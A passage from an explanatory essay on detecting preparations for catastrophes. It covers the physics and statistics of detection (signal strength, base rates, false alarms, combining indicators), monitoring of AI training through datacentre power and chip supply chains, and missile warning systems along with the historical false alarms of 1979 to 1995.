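# Detecting Preparations for Nuclear, Chemical, Biological, Cyber and AI-Enabled Catastrophes

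## What counts as a preparatory signal

A preparatory signal, or precursor, is an observable trace of an activity that has to happen before someone can deliberately cause a catastrophe. A state that wants a nuclear bomb must make or obtain the material for it. An attacker who wants to shut down a power grid has to get into its computers, and a group that wants to spread a disease has to grow the organism. Each activity leaves a physical or informational trace, called a signature, such as heat, radiation, sound, purchases or network traffic. Intelligence agencies and treaty inspectors have spent decades looking for signatures of weapons programmes, and researchers now ask whether anything similar could work for artificial intelligence (AI).

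The traces these preparations leave vary widely. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect a ballistic missile's hot exhaust within seconds of the missile leaving its silo. Observers can easily see such launches and test firings, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a background paper for the US Congress.

A small team in an ordinary laboratory can order supplies from catalogues and run a fermenter without outsiders being able to tell whether it is working on a vaccine or a weapon. *Counter Proliferation* (Lewis, Happer and colleagues, 1998), a study by the JASON group of scientists who advise the US government, compares the equipment needed to produce a militarily significant amount of a biological agent to a microbrewery in both size and emissions. The group knew of no purely technical way to detect such production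 with certainty, let alone find the site.

### The chain of preparation

Most deliberate catastrophes follow similar steps. Someone forms an intent, recruits people, acquires materials and equipment, produces a weapon or other dangerous tool, tests it, positions it and uses it. Some projects skip a step. Someone who buys stolen bomb material doesn't need to produce it, and a state can field a workable nuclear weapon without a test explosion. Which steps are visible depends on the kind of catastrophe.

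Nuclear programmes are easiest to detect while they are making bomb material. The Office of Technology Assessment saw this stage as the best opportunity for finding a secret programme because it gives off so many signatures. Weapon assembly is harder to detect. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that it can take place in small laboratories or at dispersed sites, which is why monitors have long concentrated on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. A test in the kiloton range would probably reveal the programme, but a handful of finished weapons in storage might not.

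Missile testing and release are conspicuous, and long-range missiles need many test flights. Positioning is inconspicuous because a single finished missile can be very hard to find.

A chemical weapons programme may be detectable when it buys precursor chemicals (the ingredients of the agent), and during production if inspectors can enter the plant to take samples. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) judged that the greatest difficulty is probably knowing which plant to inspect, since no highly reliable technology at the time could detect production from outside the plant.

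Biological production is even harder to detect. The later steps of bulk storage, preparing aerosol dispensers and running field trials would probably be easier to spot than growing the agent, though a state could pass some of this off as work on biological pesticides. Lewis and colleagues proposed a less obvious signal, weather research. A shift of wind can carry an agent back over the army that released it, so a state planning such an attack would want to study the lowest layer of the atmosphere, using instrumented towers and tethered balloons, in several places and at different hours and seasons. This is a sensible signal to look for when an army cares where the cloud goes, but it would do little to detect a small group that does not. Even a release can be ambiguous, because disease outbreaks also happen naturally.

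AI development leaves most of its physical traces during acquisition and production, when a developer gathers chips and runs them for a long time to train a model. Positioning leaves far fewer, since anyone who has a finished model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can copy them immediately. In a cyberattack, the intruder takes up position inside the victim's network, amid its everyday traffic.

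Sensors are of little use at the links of intent and recruitment, where the evidence comes from people. Lewis and colleagues wanted intelligence agencies to cultivate human sources as early in a programme as possible, and thought such sources might be essential for detecting biological weapons. Watching only one link also has a drawback. A chokepoint, which is a scarce input or small group of suppliers that every project of a given kind must use, is an attractive place for a monitor. But the Office of Technology Assessment warned that a cheater who knows where the monitor is can put all his effort into defeating it.

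### Four properties of a signal

*Strength* is how much of a trace reaches a sensor compared with the noise there. The missile's exhaust is a strong signal even from orbit because the background is much cooler.

*Specificity* is how strongly a trace points to the feared activity rather than to a harmless one that looks the same. For example, some breakdown products of chemical agents also come from ordinary commercial chemicals, so finding one of them in a waste stream does not prove much. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the full set of breakdown products from a particular production process is a clear signature. The full set is more specific because it leaves fewer innocent explanations, even though the sample and the instrument may be identical.

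*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapon technologies, nearly all of which have some civilian use. It rates each on distinguishability, which is close to specificity and means how easily the military use can be told from the civilian one, and on integration, or how far the technology has spread through armed forces and the civilian economy. States have agreed to limit long-range missiles, which are distinguishable and not widely integrated. They have failed to reach agreements on almost every technology that, like cyber weapons, is both hard to distinguish and widespread. Integration matters because a widespread technology produces many harmless lookalikes, and because inspectors who come to check one thing will see others that the host wants to keep secret.

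Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment wrote earlier that nuclear weapon facilities generally show fairly clear signatures. Much of the difference comes from law. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, apart from the acknowledged nuclear-weapon states, may not run nuclear facilities outside international inspection, except for military uses such as submarine propulsion. The machinery in an enrichment plant may reveal little about its owner's purpose, but if the owner has hidden the whole plant from inspectors, that alone probably indicates an illegal weapons programme. A legal rule can therefore make a trace more specific to weapons work than its physical features would. No such rule covers ordinary chemical plants, which in 1993 were also hundreds of times more numerous than nuclear facilities. When harmless plants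 outnumber weapons plants that heavily, even a fairly good indicator can flag mostly harmless ones.

*Lead time* is the time between when a signal becomes recognisable and when it is too late to prevent the harm. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that operators could switch certain multipurpose chemical plants to producing nerve agent within weeks or months. A clean inspection of such a plant is therefore little evidence of what it will be producing several months later.

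*Dispersion* means spreading an activity over many sites, people or suppliers so that no single trace is large. A government equipping a secret chemical plant can split its orders among several suppliers so that none of them sees the full purchase. But the Office of Technology Assessment thought that equipment assembled this way might endanger the workers and their neighbours, and signs of exposure in people, plants or animals near a suspect site are also evidence.

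### Two meanings of "low-energy"

People may call a preparation "low-energy" because it uses little power and gives off little heat or radiation, or, more loosely, because it needs few people, little money and small premises. The laboratory team is low-energy in both ways, which makes it easy to confuse the two senses.

The physical signs of an activity do not always reflect how many people and how much money it requires. A small crew can launch an existing missile at almost no further cost, yet the launch releases a great deal of energy. A bomb programme that used gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, would remain a large national undertaking, but the Office of Technology Assessment expected the best centrifuges to allow smaller, more efficient plants that would be difficult to detect from a distance. In AI, an Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used as a unit of computing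 capacity, draws roughly one kilowatt including its supporting equipment. A training run on 100,000 of them therefore draws about 100 megawatts, even if only a few people wrote the code.

The distinction matters in practice because each sense of "low-energy" involves different kinds of monitoring. Thermal cameras and radiation detectors pick up physical output, while auditors, customs officers and informants deal with money, goods and people. A secret programme that uses hardly any electricity may still employ two thousand people, any of whom might talk. It is therefore clearer to use "low-energy" only in the literal sense and to call the other kind of preparation "small-scale".

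### The 1993 comparison

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, contrasted conspicuous nuclear programmes with inconspicuous chemical and biological ones in an August 1993 report and again in a background paper that December. Both contain the same table of technical hurdles, which is an early, and possibly the first, public attempt to compare the three kinds of programme systematically.

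Of the weapons in the table, nuclear weapons are the hardest to make. Uranium ore is widely available, but turning it into bomb material takes a wide range of specialists and large, complex equipment that uses a lot of power. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that, in a world without international controls, the cheapest open programme to make one bomb a year would cost about $200 million. A larger secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times more, with no assurance that it would work or stay hidden.

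Chemical weapons programmes employ ordinary organic chemists and chemical engineers, and most of their equipment has legitimate industrial uses. An arsenal of hundreds of tons of agent would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. A large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million. On these figures, the cheapest nuclear bomb programme costs at least twenty times as much as a large biological arsenal. Industrial microbiologists and their equipment were already widely available in 1993, and small facilities could produce on a large scale. The main challenge is keeping the agent potent through storage, delivery and dissemination.

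The table measures difficulty, which is different from visibility. The Office of Technology Assessment connected the two through control, arguing that monitors can exploit steps that are slow or hard to master without outside help, but not steps that rely on common equipment. The foreword to the December paper explains why chemical and biological programmes are much harder to monitor than nuclear ones. Nuclear materials and the equipment for making them have few civilian applications and are tightly controlled, while most of the equipment for chemical and biological programmes has civilian uses and is widely sold. This explanation is based on specificity and hardly involves energy.

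The office did not think nuclear programmes were easy to find either. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western intelligence agencies had missed a large part of Iraq's programme, including its electromagnetic method of enriching uranium. The August report cautions that many of the signatures it lists are "likely to be ambiguous, if they are detected at all." Part of the comparison is also out of date. The office was slightly reassured that the biotechnology industry was still young, because a weapons programme had relatively few legitimate activities to hide among, but there are far more now.

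### The claim under test

The table below extends the comparison to missile launches, AI training and cyber preparation. Its entries are rough judgements that have not yet been tested, and those for AI and cyber preparation are based on the least measurement.

| Preparation | Strength | Specificity | Lead time | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch | Very high | High, though space rockets look similar at first | Minutes | Very low for a single launch |
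| Uranium enrichment | Moderate, lower with modern centrifuges | High if the plant is undeclared | Months to years | Low, a few plants |
| Chemical production | Low from outside, high in samples from inside | Low for equipment, high for the agent itself | Weeks to months | Moderate, many possible suppliers |
| Biological work | Low | Low | Days to weeks once production starts | High, small sites suffice |
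| AI training | High for the largest runs, low for modest ones | Low, since power use does not reveal purpose | Uncertain | Low for the largest runs, higher if split between sites |
| Cyber preparation | Low | Low | Uncertain, possibly very short | High |

Read down the strength column and a simple claim suggests itself: the less energy a preparation needs, the harder it is to monitor.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. For example, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors told missile types apart by measuring the neutrons the missiles gave off. There is no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome from AI in advance.

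*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes much further and calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", on the grounds that it occurs in software and that training runs can be covert. That may be true of modest runs, but it is doubtful for a run that draws as much power as a town, because the software has to execute on hardware somewhere. The same passage says that chemical and biological weapons require observable facilities that leave physical traces. For biological weapons, the Office of Technology Assessment and Lewis and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite.

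Allison and Herzog argue that 3D printing, computer-controlled machining and AI models that stand in for scarce experts could shrink the footprint of a nuclear programme faster than detection improves. Their model subtracts the detectors' capability, which starts at 50, from the proliferator's ability to evade them, which starts at 20. They chose these values to reflect a consensus that detectors are ahead today, and they offer the model as an aid to thinking, not a prediction.

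The 1993 evidence gives some reason to doubt the simple claim about energy. Iraq's enrichment effort was large, costly and industrial, yet much of it went undetected. Chemical plants are hard to judge mainly because so many legitimate ones resemble them, and a plant that used twice the electricity would be no easier to identify. Energy may govern only the strength of a signal, while monitoring more often fails on one of the other three properties. Cases where a signal is high in energy but low in specificity, or the reverse, can help separate the two explanations. For example, an order for the DNA of a dangerous virus takes almost no energy to place, but the supplier can read the sequence before making it.

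## How signal strength, background activity and rarity limit detection

Detecting a preparation from a distance involves a source that emits a signal, a path the signal travels along, a sensor, a background the signal must stand out from, and a threshold above which someone treats a reading as an alarm. A stronger source helps overcome distance and the sensor's own noise. It helps much less in distinguishing weapons projects from harmless activity that looks the same, and it does not change how rare those projects are.

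### From source to alarm

Missile-warning satellites are a good example because engineers have studied every step. *Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense* (Wilkening, 2004) gives the infrared intensity of a large intercontinental missile's exhaust plume as 1 to 10 megawatts per steradian per micron while the missile is below about 40 km. A steradian is a unit of solid angle, and a full sphere contains about 12.6 of them. "Per micron" means per one-micron-wide slice of the infrared spectrum. Much of the brightness comes from unburned fuel that catches fire as it mixes with the air. Between about 40 and 60 km, the missile moves at close to the speed of its own exhaust, mixing slows, and the plume becomes 100 to 1,000 times dimmer.

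The atmosphere absorbs some wavelengths and transmits others. The US Defense Support Program satellites work at 2.7 microns, where water vapour absorbs strongly. The absorption hides a missile near the ground, but also most of the glare from the ground. A sensor tuned to wavelengths that air transmits can see to the surface on a clear day, though not through thick cloud. Wilkening cites an American Physical Society study which concluded that such a sensor would detect a large plume by the time it reached an altitude of about 7 km. The missiles he examined take 32 to 52 seconds to climb that high.

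A sensor that can detect a dim missile plume above its own noise may still lose it among clouds. The sensor's noise comes from stray current in the detector and from warm surfaces in the telescope. Engineers call unwanted signals from the scene "clutter", and at 2.7 microns most of it is sunlight scattered by high clouds. *Advanced Electro-optical Space-Based Systems for Missile Surveillance* (Lawrie and Lomheim, 2001) simulates how a scanning sensor responds to such clouds as its line of sight moves. For one difficult scene, it sets the alarm threshold at 6 kilowatts per steradian. That is thirty times the intensity Wilkening gives for the core of a plume from a Scud B, a short-range missile, although the two works may use slightly different wavelengths.

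### Power, distance and time

Suppose a source radiates power P equally in all directions. At distance R that power has spread over a sphere with area 4πR², so the power crossing each square metre is

F = P/(4πR²)

This is the inverse-square law. If a sensor needs at least F_min to register the source, the greatest range at which it works is

R_max = √(P/(4πF_min))

Range therefore grows with the square root of power, so a source 100 times as powerful is detectable 10 times as far away. The formula leaves out absorption along the path, which shortens the range further.

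Wilkening gives the plume of a Scud B missile as an example near the limit of detection. Its core radiates about 200 watts per steradian in the relevant band. At geosynchronous orbit, roughly 36,000 km up, a telescope mirror 30 cm across would collect about 10⁻¹⁴ watts of it. He finds that this about equals the sensor's noise, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. (He prints the noise figure per square centimetre, but the arithmetic works only if it refers to the whole mirror.) The sensor can still detect the plume by adding up its readings over time.

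Adding up repeated readings makes a weak signal easier to detect because the noise partly cancels. Suppose each reading contains the same signal S plus random noise of typical size σ. After N readings, the signal adds up to NS, but the noise grows only to σ√N because some errors are positive and others negative. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore (S/σ)√N. Since N is proportional to the observing time T, the ratio improves as √T. Halving the source's power halves S, so reaching the same ratio takes four times as long. A source with a tenth of the power takes a hundred times as long.

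This relies on the noise being independent from one reading to the next. Cloud edges and warm roofs do not cancel out, and taking a hundred pictures of the same warm roof only measures the roof's signal more accurately without removing it.

A signal is also harder to detect when it drifts away from where the observer is adding it up. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the electricity use of a data centre training an AI model. Its power rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, 59% when it drifted by 0.1 cycles per second and 23% when it drifted by 0.4. A method that tracked the drift detected at least 96% of runs, even at the largest drift they tried, using only five minutes of data at a time.

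### A missile, a building and a laboratory

By Wilkening's figures, a large missile at its brightest would emit about 13 to 126 megawatts per micron of the infrared spectrum if it shone equally in every direction. Even the low end is more than the power supply of a 10-megawatt building.

Nearly all the electricity the building uses turns into heat, but most of that heat leaves as warm air or water vapour, which is much harder to see from orbit than a flame. Lewis and colleagues calculate that removing 20 megawatts by evaporation takes 40 tons of water an hour, so a 10-megawatt building cooled this way would need about 20 tons an hour. However, an intercontinental missile burns for only three to five minutes, while an observer can return to a building for months and so has more chances to detect it.

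A laboratory that draws 10 kilowatts uses a thousandth as much power as the building. If it gave off heat in the same way, a given sensor could detect it at only about one thirty-second of the distance. At equal distance, the sensor would have to average its readings for a million times as long, so a measurement that took one second for the building would take nearly twelve days for the laboratory, and any real background would change during that time.

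The laboratory also has far more lookalikes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts (100 kilowatts). Satellites can detect those above 10 megawatts fairly reliably when nobody is hiding the building. A load of 100 kilowatts is also typical of mid-size commercial electricity customers, who number in the millions. No comparable count exists for 10-kilowatt laboratories, but a load that small would be even harder to distinguish from those of ordinary premises.

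### Missed cases and false alarms

Operators must decide how strong a reading has to be to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection probability against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The curve for a useless test follows the diagonal, because the test flags real and harmless cases at the same rate. The curve for a better test bends towards the corner where detection is certain and there are no false alarms.

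The area under the curve, a common summary of a test's accuracy, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) plotted 52 sets of laboratory results for lie detectors and found a median of 0.86. The lie detectors clearly did better than guessing, but users can't predict the number of false alarms from this figure alone, because that number depends on where they set the threshold.

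If the noise follows a bell curve, the signal must stand about four standard deviations above the average background for a test to detect 95% of real cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. If the signal is half as strong and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the probability of detection, or power, falls to about 37%. Under the same assumption, a test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 would catch about a fifth of real cases at that false-alarm rate.

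Real background readings often don't follow a bell curve. Lawrie and Lomheim warn that cloud edges and coastlines cause this problem, which is why they simulated whole scenes pixel by pixel. If extreme readings are more common than the curve predicts, false alarms will be too.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the test runs. Kimpson and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of innocent five-minute windows would exceed it. A day has 288 such windows, so an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day if every window counted separately.

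### One hidden site among 10,000

Imagine that one secret weapons site is hidden among 10,000 candidate buildings. A test detects a real site 95% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will probably flag the real site, but it will also flag about 100 of the other 9,999. The probability that any particular flagged building is the real one is

0.95/(0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0094

or just under 1%. A test that sounds excellent has produced a list that is almost entirely wrong. People who hear "95% accurate" tend to forget how rare the real cases are, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

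Raising the threshold shortens the list, but at a price. The table applies the bell-curve assumption to the same 10,000 buildings.

| False-alarm rate | Detection probability | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 10 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 1 | 37% |

Catching more of the real sites hardly helps unless the false-alarm rate also falls. If the test never missed a real site but still flagged 1% of harmless ones, a flagged building would have only a 1% chance of being a real site. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reached the same conclusion about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The false-alarm rate limits the software's performance, and the rate required may be too low to achieve. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT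 Security Breaches* notes that security staff facing these false alarms waste money if they act on every alarm and might as well have no system if they ignore them.

Starting with fewer candidates makes a positive result more reliable. If there were ten buildings instead of 10,000, the same test, which detects 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings, would make a flagged building about 91% likely to be the real one. According to the National Research Council, how often a diagnostic test goes wrong depends on its accuracy, its threshold and the base rate, which is the share of candidates that are real targets. The base rate is part of the reason a lie detector may be some use when police question a few suspects about a known crime, but very little when an agency screens thousands of employees for spies. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for such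 screening, according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), a news release about its report.

Lewis and colleagues thought that pictures of suspected chemical weapons plants would be useful, but that analysts would probably need an informant or another kind of sensor to narrow down where to look. A tip that cuts 10,000 candidate sites to ten raises the final probability that a flagged site is a weapons plant more than a large improvement in the camera would.

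### Combining indicators

Another solution is to look for a second sign. The arithmetic is simplest with odds and likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the feared activity is real than if it is not. For the test above, it is 0.95/0.01 = 95. The odds before testing are 1 to 9,999, and a positive result multiplies them by 95, giving 95 to 9,999, which is the same 0.94% probability calculated earlier.

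If a second indicator of the same quality, independent of the first, is also positive, it multiplies the odds by 95 again. The odds become 9,025:9,999, a probability of about 47%. The second test clears about 99 of the 100 harmless buildings on the list. Whether 47% justifies a search depends on the consequences of searching the wrong place.

Requiring two independent indicators leaves about one false alarm, the same as the higher threshold in the last row of the table, but it catches the real site about 90% of the time instead of 60%. If a second indicator is available, using it is much better than raising the threshold on the first.

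The improvement depends on requiring both signs. A monitor who investigates every building that shows *either* sign will detect the real site 99.75% of the time but will also have about 200 false alarms. Each rule has its own advantage, and a monitor cannot get the full benefit of both at once. Koopmanschap and Barten say that combining independent methods raises the probability of detection, which is true of the "either" rule. Wilkening recommends using infrared with radar partly because the pair helps to eliminate false alarms, which is an advantage of the "both" rule.

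Two indicators are independent here if a harmless building that triggers one is no more likely than other harmless buildings to trigger the second. Two thermal cameras aren't independent, because a bakery that shows up as hot on one will show up as hot on the other. If a fifth of the harmless buildings flagged by the first camera also trigger the second, instead of 1%, about 20 false alarms remain. The second result then has a likelihood ratio of less than 5, and the final probability is about 4% rather than 47%. If the cameras always agree, the second adds no information. A thermal image and a customs record are probably a better pair, because most things that make a building hot don't make its imports look suspicious.

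The same problem arises when an observer combines many readings from one sensor. Kimpson and colleagues compared each five-minute window with 5,000 simulated innocent ones and used the result to update a running score. A window that looked more like training than all 5,000 multiplied the score by about 35, a middling one multiplied it by about 0.7, and a score above 1,000 triggered an alarm. They got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent operation, close to their target of one in 1,000.

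That guarantee assumes that windows of innocent activity are independent of one another, but Kimpson and colleagues caution that in a real facility they may not be. Their method detects training by its regular rhythm, and a data centre that answers users' requests in regular batches could have a similar rhythm all day. Each new window would then add to the misleading evidence of training.

### Where energy does not decide the matter

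A purchase order, like the DNA order mentioned earlier, carries almost no energy, but the supplier knows what the customer wants, how much, and where to send it. If the supplier has to report sales, the monitor learns all this at any distance and without averaging measurements.

Monitoring a chokepoint works best when few people have a harmless reason to buy the item. If a supplier has only 50 customers and one of them is running a weapons project, an indicator with a likelihood ratio of 95 makes a flagged customer about 66% likely to be the one running it. If there is one such project among 10,000 buyers of ordinary laboratory glassware, the same indicator makes a flagged customer less than 1% likely to be the one running it. A monitor with that many orders might only have time to check a random sample.

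AI chips come from an unusually narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to print the most advanced chips. A monitor can watch these few companies, even though a finished chip in a crate gives off no detectable signal.

Monitoring chokepoints can also miss some projects. Tracking new sales does not reveal what people bought before the monitoring began, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding existing chips as a separate and harder problem. The less of an item a project needs, the easier it is to steal or divert in transit. Some projects can also use a substitute, in which case the item is not a true chokepoint.

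A building's heat may be easy to measure but reveal little about what happens inside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. If a secret AI facility and a cryptocurrency mine are equally likely to draw 75 megawatts, observing that load has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. Measuring the load more precisely would not change the odds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that methods for finding underground sites may also be unable to tell a data centre from other underground construction.

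### Where the rates come from

The 95% and 1% in these examples are assumptions, and in practice someone has to measure both rates. The false-alarm rate is usually easier to measure because harmless buildings are plentiful. Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated data, so their false-alarm rate holds only if real background activity resembles the simulation. They therefore suggest that a working monitor should set its threshold using periods when the data centre is known not to be training.

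Estimating the probability of detection requires real cases. Missile warning has some, and Wilkening notes that US satellites detected Scud launches during the 1991 Gulf War. There are almost none for engineered pandemics or AI-enabled catastrophes. To be 95% confident that a method catches at least 95% of real cases, a tester would need to see it catch about 60 in a row. The historical record of secret weapons programmes does not contain that many comparable examples, and it is biased because it leaves out programmes that nobody discovered.

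Staged tests are the usual substitute for real cases. Polygraph researchers used mock crimes, but the National Research Council objected that the consequences of lying in these experiments almost never resembled those in real investigations. Polygraph examiners replied that the experiments understate accuracy because real suspects are more motivated, but the council found no good evidence for this. It also noted that a test's accuracy may vary between situations. A team hired to imitate a secret laboratory has a similar limitation, because it can only use concealment methods it has thought of.

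An error in the detection probability matters little when interpreting an alarm, but a great deal when a search finds nothing. If the true figure in the 10,000-building example were 50% instead of 95%, a flagged building's chance of being real would fall from about 0.9% to 0.5%, which is very low either way. But suppose inspectors begin with even odds that a secret site is among the candidates, then visit every flagged building and find nothing. With a detection probability of 95%, they can lower their estimate to about 5%. If the true figure is 50%, there is still a one-in-three chance that the site exists.

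## Missile launches and nuclear tests

Of the events compared here, a ballistic missile launch gives off the strongest signal and leaves the least time to act. An underground nuclear test also releases a great deal of energy, but a state can muffle the explosion.

### From ignition to decision

An intercontinental missile fired from a silo takes about 30 minutes to reach a target 10,000 km away. Within about a minute of launch, an infrared satellite in high orbit can detect its exhaust. A single hot spot could be a fire or a glint of sunlight, so software compares several readings to check that the spot moves like a rocket. A second satellite at another angle helps locate the missile.

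While the engines burn, analysts can work out where the missile came from and roughly which way it is heading. They can't yet say where it will land, because that depends on its speed when the engines stop. On a 10,000 km flight, a 1% change in that speed moves the point of impact by roughly 400 km. The bright infrared signal ends when the engines stop, after three to five minutes.

Radar has to follow the missile from there. A ground radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, but the curve of the Earth blocks its view of anything low and far away. A missile at height h comes into view only within a ground distance of

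d = R arccos(R/(R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 km, and the arccosine is in radians. At a height of 200 km, that distance is about 1,600 km. At 1,000 km, it is about 3,400 km. A radar 5,000 km ahead of the silo would therefore see nothing until roughly eight to ten minutes after ignition. The echo is also weak. Because the inverse-square law applies on the way out and again on the way back, doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth. In exchange, radar measures the missile's course precisely enough to predict where it will land.

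Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, then tell US leaders how confident they are that the attack is real. If radar confirms the launch 10 minutes into the flight, and sending orders and firing missiles in reply takes another 5 to 10, the president has perhaps 10 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine off the coast could land 10 to 15 minutes after launch, leaving almost no time to decide.

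### The warning systems in 2026

The US satellites that Wilkening described are no longer in service. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program. Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, began as a programme in the mid-1990s, according to the congressional auditor GAO, and it now carries the main load. The trade publication MeriTalk counts six dedicated satellites in geosynchronous orbit and two more sensors aboard classified satellites on long polar orbits. (It gives the count under the name of the next system, which had not launched a geosynchronous satellite at the time.)

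That next system will have two geosynchronous satellites and two polar ones. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reports that technical problems and a queue for rockets delayed the first geosynchronous launch from late 2025 to March 2026 at the earliest. In October 2026 the Space Force was still preparing to field its new warning architecture, according to Albon.

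The United States is also building a layer of satellites in low orbit. *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites* (Smith, 2026) describes plans for 28 missile-tracking satellites in the first operational batch, which should enter service in 2027. A sensor 1,000 km from a missile receives about 1,300 times as much of its light as one 36,000 km away, so it has a better chance of following dim objects. But each low satellite sees much less of the Earth, so the network needs many of them. The United States also has large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and England, along the likely paths of attack.

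Russia launched six Tundra early-warning satellites between 2015 and 2022, into elliptical orbits that keep them over the northern hemisphere for long periods. It is unclear from public information how many still work. If few do, Russia depends more heavily on its ring of ground radars, which give later warning. Those radars are vulnerable to attack. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged one at Armavir in southern Russia.

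China developed early warning later. It has several infrared satellites in high orbit and large radars on its territory, and Russia has said it is helping China build a warning system. China has published little about how well its network performs.

### Why two kinds of sensor

To confirm a missile warning, US officers look for agreement between two sensors that work on different physical principles, a practice they call dual phenomenology. Infrared sensors detect heat and light, and radar detects objects that reflect radio waves. In October 1960, a new US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and its computers classified them as missiles. An infrared satellite would have detected no exhaust. Sunlit clouds can look like a missile plume to an infrared sensor, but they return no missile-like radar echo.

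If each system produced one false warning a year, lasting ten minutes, and the warnings were independent, both systems would be wrong at the same moment about once in 26,000 years. This calculation also assumes that the two warnings reach officers separately. If both pass through one computer, a fault in that computer can produce false warnings from both systems. Requiring both warnings also means waiting for radar, which uses up about a third of the missile's flight time.

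### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other US command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a realistic test scenario had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, found that none had detected a missile, and within about six minutes judged the alarm false. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site.

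The screens showed another false attack on 3 June 1980. They displayed 2 missiles, then 200, and the totals kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The erratic numbers made officers suspicious, and the sensor sites had again detected nothing. After the fault recurred three days later, engineers traced it to a failed 46-cent chip in the communications equipment. The equipment constantly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip was changing some of the zeros to twos.

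On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one US missile launch and then four more. The satellites viewed the US missile fields from a shallow angle so that a missile's plume would stand out against the blackness of space, but that night sunlight reflected off high clouds into the sensor. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm before ground radars could confirm or contradict it. He distrusted the new system and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The radars later detected no missiles. His reasoning was sensible, but it would have misled him if the United States had fired a small first salvo.

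On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising off the Norwegian coast. It was a scientific rocket launched to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of a US submarine missile, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase that let him authorise a nuclear strike. The alarm ended within minutes, when tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

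Better sensors could have prevented at most one of the four alarms, the 1983 one, which came from background that resembled a missile. In 1979 and 1980 the errors arose downstream of the sensors. In 1995 the radar correctly tracked a real rocket, but the crew didn't know its purpose. These are the best-documented cases, and Russia and China may have had others that they never disclosed.

### Signs before a launch

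A government that wants more than half an hour of warning of a missile attack has to look for launch preparations, but some missiles need hardly any. A solid-fuelled missile in a silo can be fired within minutes of an order, and nothing outside the silo needs to change first.

Other forces do have to move. Mobile launchers leave their garages and spread out along roads and through forests, and satellites can photograph the empty garages. Submarines leave port, though some are always at sea, so the warning sign would be several extra departures at once. Russia keeps many of its shorter-range warheads in central depots and needs special vehicles and guards to move them to the units that would fire them. A higher state of alert can show up in radio traffic, in bombers being loaded or in leaders moving to shelters. These signs might give hours or days of warning, compared with minutes after a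 launch.

Most signs that a state is preparing to launch missiles are only weak evidence of a planned attack. Armies regularly practise dispersing their launchers, and a state that fears being struck first has good reason to do the same. A photograph of dispersed launchers may therefore show preparation for an attack or fear of one. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger.

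Leaders' statements can also differ from what their forces do. In February 2022, President Vladimir Putin publicly ordered Russia's nuclear forces into a special mode of combat duty, but US officials said they saw no significant change in what those forces were doing. The movements expected from such an order would probably have been visible, so their absence was useful evidence.

### Agreements that made forces easier to read

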